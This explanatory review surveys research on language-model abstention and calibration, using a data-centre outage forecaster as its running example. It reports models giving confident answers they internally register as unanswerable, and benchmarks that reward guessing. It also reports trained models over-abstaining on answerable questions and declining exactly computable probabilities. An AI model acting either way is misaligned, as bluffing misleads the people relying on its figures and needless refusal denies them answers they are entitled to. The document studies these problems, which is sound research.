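Adding that step cut the overall rate from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%, so a longer prompt doesn't explain most of the improvement. An operator could likewise ask the outage AI what kind of uncertainty it faces before asking for a figure.

### The same model on different questions

Large differences between models are lost in the averages. The table shows how often six of them gave a probability. The first three columns of figures come from the 24 price questions, and the last comes from a separate set of questions about cryptocurrency, sport and the weather.

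| Model | Small panel | Full panel | Full panel with false indicators | Crypto, sport and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% or more | 88% or more | 88% or more | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |

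On the price questions, the three Claude models account for nearly all of the effect. Four of the twelve models never gave a probability, though one of those, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software couldn't read. Three others nearly always gave one, whatever the panel contained. These results therefore don't show that impressive-looking data makes language models in general overconfident.

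A model's caution also seems to vary with the type of question. Haiku looks susceptible on the price questions and perfectly restrained on the others, while Opus is roughly the reverse. An operator who tested an AI on share prices would learn little about how it would respond to a question about outages.

General ability doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Aggarwal cites AgentAbstain, a benchmark of paired tasks in which an AI agent should act on one and hold back on the other. The best of 17 models reached 59.5% accuracy on the pairs.

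### Why 50% may be the right answer

Aggarwal treats declining as the correct response to the price questions, but this is doubtful. When a price is about equally likely to rise or fall, "50%" is a good forecast. Giving that answer takes a different skill from recognising that one has no hypothesis about how an event could happen.

Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment, even 50%, and most of the models' answers were close to 50%. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% reduces the commitment rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 7.5%. So about six in seven of the supposed failures were forecasts between 35% and 65%.

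The problem is even clearer in the weather questions. Their panel included a probability of rain from a forecasting system, which has some skill even ten days ahead. If the panel showed a 24% chance of rain and the model answered 24%, Aggarwal scored that reasonable forecast as a mistake. Aggarwal acknowledges this and calls the weather results only suggestive.

The models' share-price forecasts, however, were worse than always saying 50%. With the full panel, their average Brier score was 0.281, compared with 0.250 for a constant 50%. When they put the chance of a rise at 55% to 65%, the price rose only 35% of the time. They tended to follow recent trends, and over this period prices more often went the other way. The models were all forecasting the same 40 cases and usually agreed with each other, so this is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than that many independent forecasts would be,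 but it does show that they had no good reason to move away from 50%.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about why models answer than about when they should. Their willingness to give a probability depended partly on how much data they saw, even when the data didn't help. An AI that forecasts outages could make a similar mistake with a dashboard of voltages and temperatures. Those readings may help it estimate the risk of a power or cooling failure, but they contain no information about whether the fire-suppression gas damages disks.

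### When "cannot be determined" counts as correct

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, came closer to testing events without a model. The paper's theory is that longer reasoning does harm when someone can't tell how reliable their own evidence is. To test this, Bogdan built FEH-79, a benchmark of 79 questions about one-off forecasts, invented situations, moral dilemmas and dealings with unpredictable opponents.

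The main experiment used 31 of these questions, mostly forecasts and invented situations. One forecast was about whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030, and another question was about a measuring instrument that doesn't exist. Bogdan compared them with 14 control questions that had definite answers: six multiplications and eight questions about chance, such as the probability that a fair coin lands heads.

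Nobody yet knows the answers to the forecasts, so Bogdan couldn't score them in the usual way. Each of the 31 questions included "cannot be determined" as an option, which Bogdan always counted as correct. To choose the questions, Bogdan asked four models each candidate several times, replacing it if they nearly always gave the same definite answer and keeping it if they disagreed or agreed that nobody could determine the answer.

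Seven models then answered each question under five instructions about how long to reason, from answering immediately to working through about 15 steps or reasoning without a limit. They chose "cannot be determined" 77.1% of the time when they answered immediately, but 62.1% to 66.5% when they reasoned first. The average fall was 12.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points on the control questions. Bogdan's headline figure of 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5) comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between language models.

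The effect was strong in three Qwen models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed smaller effects that were inconclusive on their own, and the smallest model, Phi-3.5, did better when it reasoned. None of the seven was a specialised reasoning model. In a stricter analysis that let the effect of reasoning vary between questions, the probability of an effect in the predicted direction was 93.5%, below the 95% Bogdan had required for the main test.

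How we interpret the fall depends on whether "cannot be determined" was the best answer. It is a fair response to the African trade question if the only alternatives are yes and no, but a forecaster could estimate a probability from the current share of trade and how quickly it has changed. Such events are hard to predict but not outside the model, and Bogdan planned to take about half the forecasting questions from sources such as Metaculus, where people assign probabilities to them.

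Some invented questions may have definite answers. In one of Bogdan's examples, term k + 1 of a made-up type of sequence can be at most 1 + 1/k times term k. The question is whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on is a sequence of this type "of order 1". The first three increases are 50%, 11% and 5%, within the limits of 100%, 50% and 33%, and the later terms obey the rule too. "Cannot be determined" is defensible because "order" is never defined. But a model that worked through the inequality and answered "yes" would have reasoned well and still been marked wrong. Bogdan replaced another mathematical question because models could solve it.

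A model might also choose "cannot be determined" just because it is offered, as some models did with "none of these". In *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), one version of a small model chose it for 86.5% of the questions in a science test where it was never right. Bogdan's control questions asked for numbers, so they can't rule out a similar bias. Longer reasoning made models choose the option less often, perhaps because some became worse at recognizing uncertainty and others became less biased toward the option.

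### Signs that a model recognises the problem

A model that answers an unanswerable question may not have noticed that the question is unanswerable, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked inside five reasoning models for evidence of which happens. They used mathematics problems that researchers had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. In the prompt, they instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems.

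The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that used the numbers a model computes internally to predict whether the problem it was working on was answerable. The probes became more accurate as the models reasoned, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal states therefore contained information about answerability that often didn't affect their answers.

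Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. In more than half of the cases where a model kept reasoning until it ran out of space when not interrupted, it could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted. Many models could also explain why a problem was unanswerable, although the prompt had already stated that it was.

These results fit Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that models write out doubts that then don't affect their answers. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses. The probe might also learn to detect signs that someone has altered a problem, such as an awkward sentence where a fact was removed.

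Language models also seem to have a separate internal mechanism for declining, which can operate when nothing is wrong with the question. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with abstention, then strengthened it while models answered ordinary questions. Four of the five models abstained 94% to 99% of the time. When the researchers added a random pattern instead, the rate was 1% to 6%. A model's abstention therefore doesn't prove that it has detected a gap in its knowledge.

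It is also unclear whether a signal for unanswerable mathematics would work for an off-model event. A model that tries to solve a problem with a missing number will get stuck at the step that needs it. The outage AI, however, can add up its three listed causes and finish the calculation, and nothing in the working would reveal that a fourth cause was missing.

### A test that separates the three cases

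None of these studies compares all three of a coin toss, a missing fact and an off-model event. AbstentionBench mixes missing facts with unknown futures. Aggarwal compares near-even price moves with facts the model can read from a panel. Bogdan comes closest by including coin tosses among the controls, but has no questions that a model could answer by looking something up. Most of the one-off forecasts in that study also concern possibilities that anyone could list.

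A better test would need to reward different responses to different questions.

| Question | Good response | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Will this fair coin land heads? | "50%" | Declining |
| Did the generator pass its last inspection? | Check the record | Guessing when the record is available |
| Will an unlisted cause bring the centre down next year? | An estimate from past surprises, or an explanation of why there is no basis for one | Answering zero because the listed probabilities add up to 100% |

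The outage question is the hardest to include, because researchers have to know about a possibility that the model doesn't. They could invent a machine with several ways of failing, so that the model couldn't have learned about them in training, and give it reports that mention only some of them. They could repeat this with many machines to check whether the model left about the right amount of probability for the missing failures. They could also withhold all the reports for some machines, to see whether the model stopped giving precise figures when it had nothing to base them on.

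## Can training teach a model when to decline?

Developers could also train a model with a test like this by rewarding good responses. But the most common way of scoring language models gives them an incentive never to decline.

### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who thinks an answer has a 5% chance of being right expects 0.05 points for writing it down and none for leaving a blank, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give partial credit. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore teach them to guess.

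Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen level of confidence. "I don't know" still scores zero. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being correct is above a threshold set by the penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, for example, a penalty of 3 points sets the threshold at 75%. Printing the threshold in the instructions for each question would mean that a model doesn't have to guess how cautious the examiner wants it to be.

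The idea goes back to pattern recognition research, where Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, in which the system should reject when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from rejecting. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should decline when p is at most 1 − c. Kalai and colleagues' penalty gives the same rule with c equal to 1 − t. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example. For a yes-or-no question, the system then answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if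 it is below 20%, and otherwise declines.

Chow's rule assumes that the system's probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that the rule does badly when the estimates are far off. This limitation is serious for off-model events. The outage AI originally gave an unlisted outage a probability of zero because its list was too short, so it would answer "no" with complete confidence, whatever the threshold. A penalty that encourages a model to decline when it is unsure doesn't address this kind of error.

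### Why the penalty fails for probabilities

The penalty also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. A forecaster who gives a probability needs a different score, such as the Brier score. An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. Suppose declining costs a fixed 0.16. By Chow's rule, the AI should decline when p(1 − p) is at least 0.16, which means between 20% and 80%. (*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) derives the general version for squared errors, which is to decline when the variance of the outcome exceeds the cost.)

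| Question | Probability | Expected Brier score | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this fair coin land heads? | 50% | 0.25 | Decline |
| Will there be a power failure? | 6% | 0.056 | Answer |
| Will there be an unlisted outage? (based on thousands of records) | 2% | 0.020 | Answer |
| Will there be an unlisted outage? (a guess) | 2% | 0.020 | Answer |

This is nearly the reverse of what the operator needs. The AI declines the coin toss, about which it knows everything relevant, and guesses on the off-model question. Changing the penalty for declining doesn't help. To make the AI decline at 2%, the penalty would have to be below 0.02, and the AI would then also decline the power failure and the coin toss. If the penalty were above 0.25, the AI would never decline. No fixed penalty can make the AI treat the last two rows differently, because the score depends only on the size of the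 number, so a reward for declining has to depend on the grounds for declining.

Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if more knowledge could remove it and *aleatoric* if it comes from chance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a die. Not knowing how many sides it has is epistemic, and not knowing which side will come up is aleatoric. A better reward would make a model decline because of epistemic uncertainty but not because of aleatoric uncertainty.

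Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no score based on single outcomes can reward honest reports of epistemic uncertainty in the way the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. Keynes's two urns show why. A forecaster gives white a probability of one half for both, but knows the proportions only in the first. Let R be any report the forecaster could make, including "I know the proportions" and "I have no idea". If L is the penalty for that report after each colour, the expected penalty is

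½ L(R, white) + ½ L(R, black).

This is the same for both urns, so the best report for one is also the best for the other. The forecaster gains nothing by reporting that it has less information about the second. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, an earlier paper, found that the scores researchers had proposed rewarded models for reporting more or less confidence than was warranted.

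Drawing twice avoids the problem. If someone puts the ball back and draws again, the two balls from the first urn will match half the time. The two from the second urn will match two thirds of the time if every proportion is equally likely. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. They give it the first answer when it predicts the second, then measure how much the first answer changes its prediction. If the model already has the right probabilities, the first answer can't improve them. The method worked better than existing ones on ambiguous images, an artificial language task and a navigation task. But next year will happen only once at this data centre, so the operator would have to use other centres as the second draw and hope that they are similar enough.

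### Rewards for declining

Even for ordinary factual questions, the threshold penalty is harder to use in practice than in theory. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. A right answer earned 1 − t points and a wrong one lost t, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring multiplied by 1 − t. When the researchers only told the model the threshold, it averaged −0.141 points on trivia questions, whereas always declining would have scored zero.

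They then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. Four versions averaged between −0.027 and +0.009, and none of the three changes they compared made a consistent difference. One reason may be that if a model answers on every attempt, raising the threshold lowers all its scores equally, so training doesn't make declining more likely.

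Leaving the original model alone and training a separate checker to judge its answers worked better. The checker let through 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the original model's confidence, let through 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. But on a second collection of factual questions, the checker's average score was −0.012, so declining everything would have been better. Some answers counted as wrong were correct but worded differently, though fixing the ones the researchers found in a sample still left the average slightly below zero.

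In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a model with 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate amount c for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". The fallback has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is below c. But with standard reinforcement learning, small changes in c produced extreme behaviour. In a maze with a distant goal and an easily reached safe square, a model hardly ever used the safe square when c was 0.1, but when c was 0.3 or more it always went there instead of trying to reach the goal.

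Once a model almost always falls back, it makes too few other attempts to learn from. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, avoids this by maximising

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error).

The first term falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, so a model that has stopped trying still gets a strong training signal to start again.

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters this way and tested it on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. At its most cautious setting, its error rate fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model had been solving at most 21% of the problems, so it now declined nearly three quarters of them. It chose well which ones to decline, since declining at random often enough to cut errors that far would have lowered its success rate to below 3%.

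Some of this caution carried over to AbstentionBench, which covers history, medicine and other subjects. Arora and colleagues measured it with an F1 score, which is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should and few of the ones it shouldn't. The cautious setting scored 0.677, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for abstaining could substantially reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models.

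With GracefulRL, the model learns from its own successes and failures, so nobody has to label which problems are too hard. Someone still has to check each result, which is easy for a mathematics problem but not for a 2% forecast of an outage.

### Getting models to act on their doubts

Models often write out a doubt and then answer anyway, so some researchers have tried to train them to stop when they notice a problem. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models usually identified missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. They designed a reward that gives up to half a point for a correct response and takes away up to half a point for continuing afterwards:

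reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. Suppose a model notices the gap in its 10th sentence and correctly declines. It earns about 0.92 if it stops after 12 sentences and 0.63 if it continues to 40.

Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, abstention improved by an average of 14.7% and reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points, compared with 9 with a length penalty alone. But rewarding correct responses alone also improved abstention, with a similar loss of accuracy, so the efficiency term may explain the shorter reasoning better than it explains the improved abstention.

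In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) taught a model to abstain from unanswerable questions using only one training question. It asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives only the rate after the 16th minute. They gave one copy of the model a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. They then trained another copy, without the instruction, to respond as the first would.

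After ten updates on a payphone question that left out the rate, Qwen3-4B declined 86.1% of unanswerable questions in a varied test, up from 47.0%. It declined 74.8% with the instruction alone and 76.7% after training on 1,120 questions. The model didn't improve when Li and Gu trained it on the payphone question with the rate included, so the gain seems to have come from the missing information rather than the extra practice.

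Despite this gain, the model got worse at answerable questions. It had never declined one before, but now it declined 3.2% of them, and its accuracy on them fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. A smaller model's overall score peaked at 80.4% after four updates and then fell to 73.1% by the tenth. Li and Gu attribute this drop to growing caution, but that is hard to reconcile with their final results, in which the smaller model wrongly declined only 0.3% of answerable questions.

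One example was enough because the model could already detect missing information and only had to learn to act on it. This kind of training may therefore do little for the outage AI if it has no sign that a cause is missing from its list.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, warn that training models directly on when to refuse may teach them to recognise familiar kinds of unanswerable question. They instead trained models to compare two attempts at a problem and judge which reasoning was more trustworthy, then gave them ordinary mathematical training. At 14 billion parameters, this raised the F1 score for abstention by 5.6 points out of 100 and mathematics scores by 2.2 points, compared with ordinary training alone.

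They also argue that ordinary training makes models worse at abstaining, but their results are mixed. Ordinary training reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 70.2 to 64.7 when the prompt told it to abstain if necessary, but raised the score from 54.2 to 60.8 without that instruction.

### Training on dice and coins

Aggarwal found that leading models often gave a probability for a share price when they saw a panel of market indicators, and also trained a small model to decline in such cases. The 3-billion-parameter model learned from 540 invented questions, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unknowable questions came with an impressive but useless panel of data. Aggarwal paired these with questions the model could answer from the panel, so that it couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw one.

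The trained model gave no probability for any of the original 40 share-price questions, even with the full panel, whereas the leading models had given one more than half the time. It still answered every matched question that the data could settle. Across six training runs, it declined unknowable questions more often than answerable ones, by 62 to 100 percentage points for cryptocurrency, 83 to 100 for sport and 75 to 100 for the weather. The training set included 24 sports questions, but removing them hardly changed the results for sport.

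A model could have done well on these tests by declining every question about the future. Aggarwal checked for this with answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unknowable questions about the present, such as whether a die that someone has rolled and covered shows at least a certain number. The model declined none of the 48 questions about the future and all 54 about the present.

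The training became unreliable when the answer format did not allow reasoning. In that format, one run still separated the two kinds of question by 83 to 100 points, while another scored zero in all three subjects. The models usually requested a pointless web search instead of giving a probability. But after one training run on a slightly smaller set of questions, the model gave a probability for all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions that it should have declined.

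One run also over-abstained, declining 45.8% of the answerable weather questions in the restrictive format, though the main runs had declined no answerable questions in these subjects when they could reason. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. The model also remained too confident, averaging 84% confidence when it was right 57% of the time. Aggarwal had used only 10% and 90% as target probabilities in training, which gave the model little chance to learn values in between.

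A more basic problem is that the training taught the model to decline questions about fair dice and coins. It therefore learned to withhold probabilities it could have calculated exactly, such as the 1/6 chance of rolling a six. The model's success with share prices shows that a small amount of training can change when a model declines, and that the change can carry over to new subjects. But this model learned to distinguish random outcomes from settled ones, whereas a data-centre operator needs an AI that answers when it knows the odds and becomes more cautious when it doesn't.

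### The missing label

Researchers can label a payphone question as unanswerable because they removed the rate themselves, but they can't do the same for an off-model event. To label an outage from the fire-suppression gas as outside the AI's model, a developer has to know that the gas might damage disks. Once a training question mentions that possibility, the AI has a hypothesis about it. Training the AI to decline the question would teach it not to assign a probability to a cause it can now describe, but would teach it nothing about causes nobody has described.

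The developer could ask about "any cause not on the list", without naming a specific cause. Whether the AI should decline would then depend on the evidence. It can make a rough estimate from 20 outage records, but may have no basis for one if there are no records. If the developer labelled every such question "decline", the AI would learn to ignore useful records.

Some of the labels could come from events after an AI's training data end. Suppose the data end in 2025, and the AI lists the causes of outages it knows. If engineers find in 2026 that some outages had causes missing from the list, those outages were off-model for that AI, even though nobody described their causes in advance. The developer could use many such cases to train the AI to estimate how often unlisted causes occur. However, the cases would accumulate slowly, and each cause would stop being new once it entered the training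 data. An unlisted cause also wouldn't prove that the AI should have declined, since an estimate of 2% for such causes might have been well calibrated.

### Simulated worlds with something hidden

Invented machines with hidden failures, like those in the proposed test, could provide far more cases. The developer still has to think of each failure, but the question doesn't reveal it to the model.

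Arora and colleagues ran a partly similar experiment with Minesweeper, a game in which players uncover squares and lose if they hit a hidden mine. They trained a model on puzzles that took 8 turns to solve, then tested it on puzzles with a limit of 12 turns. The fallback was to survive until the turns ran out without solving the puzzle. The model trained with a fallback reward of 0.5 was both more cautious and more successful than one trained without it. It solved 77.4% of the puzzles and hit a mine in 6.0%, while the other model solved 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%.

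But only the locations of the mines were hidden. The model's hypothesis space already included a mine under any covered square, so no outcome fell outside it. To make the game a test of off-model events, the developer would have to add a danger that isn't in the rules, such as mines that occasionally move.

Simulation can also get around the scoring problem, because a developer can run the same world thousands of times and measure the true chance q of an event. If a model reports r, its expected Brier score is the sum of (r − q)², which comes from the model's error in estimating q, and q(1 − q), which comes from chance. In real life we see only one outcome and can't separate the two. In a simulation, the developer can score only the first part and set a fixed penalty, say 0.01, for declining.

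For a coin known to be fair, the expected penalty for answering 50% is then zero, so the model answers. For the urn with unknown proportions, if every proportion is equally likely, the expected penalty for answering 50% is 1/12, or about 0.083, so the model should decline. After ten white balls in a row, the expected penalty for its best estimate falls to about 0.006, and it should answer. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this reward depends on the grounds for the probability.

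Rare events would need a different scale. Suppose the true risk of an unlisted outage is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%. The best single estimate is 2.75%, and its expected penalty is only about 0.0005. The model would therefore answer, even though the backup is worth buying at 5% but not at 0.5%. The developer could instead score the cost of the resulting decision. At 2.75%, the operator buys the backup for 2 units, which wastes 1.5 units if the true risk is 0.5%. The expected waste is 0.75 units, so the model should decline if an engineer could find the true risk for less than that.

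None of the training experiments described here used a reward of this kind. If developers hid a failure in 30% of their simulated machines, a model might just learn to assign a 30% probability to one, which would be useless for a real data centre. Developers could vary that share widely so that the model had to rely on evidence from each machine, such as how many of its past failures had happened only once. But the hidden failures would still be limited to what the developers could imagine. Terven and colleagues' checker lost its advantage over always declining when it moved from one collection of factual questions to another, and a simulated machine differs from a data centre much more than those collections differ from each other. Developers could at least test whether the training carries over to surprises that someone else invented, by having one team build the simulated machines for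 training and another team, working separately, build the ones for the final test.
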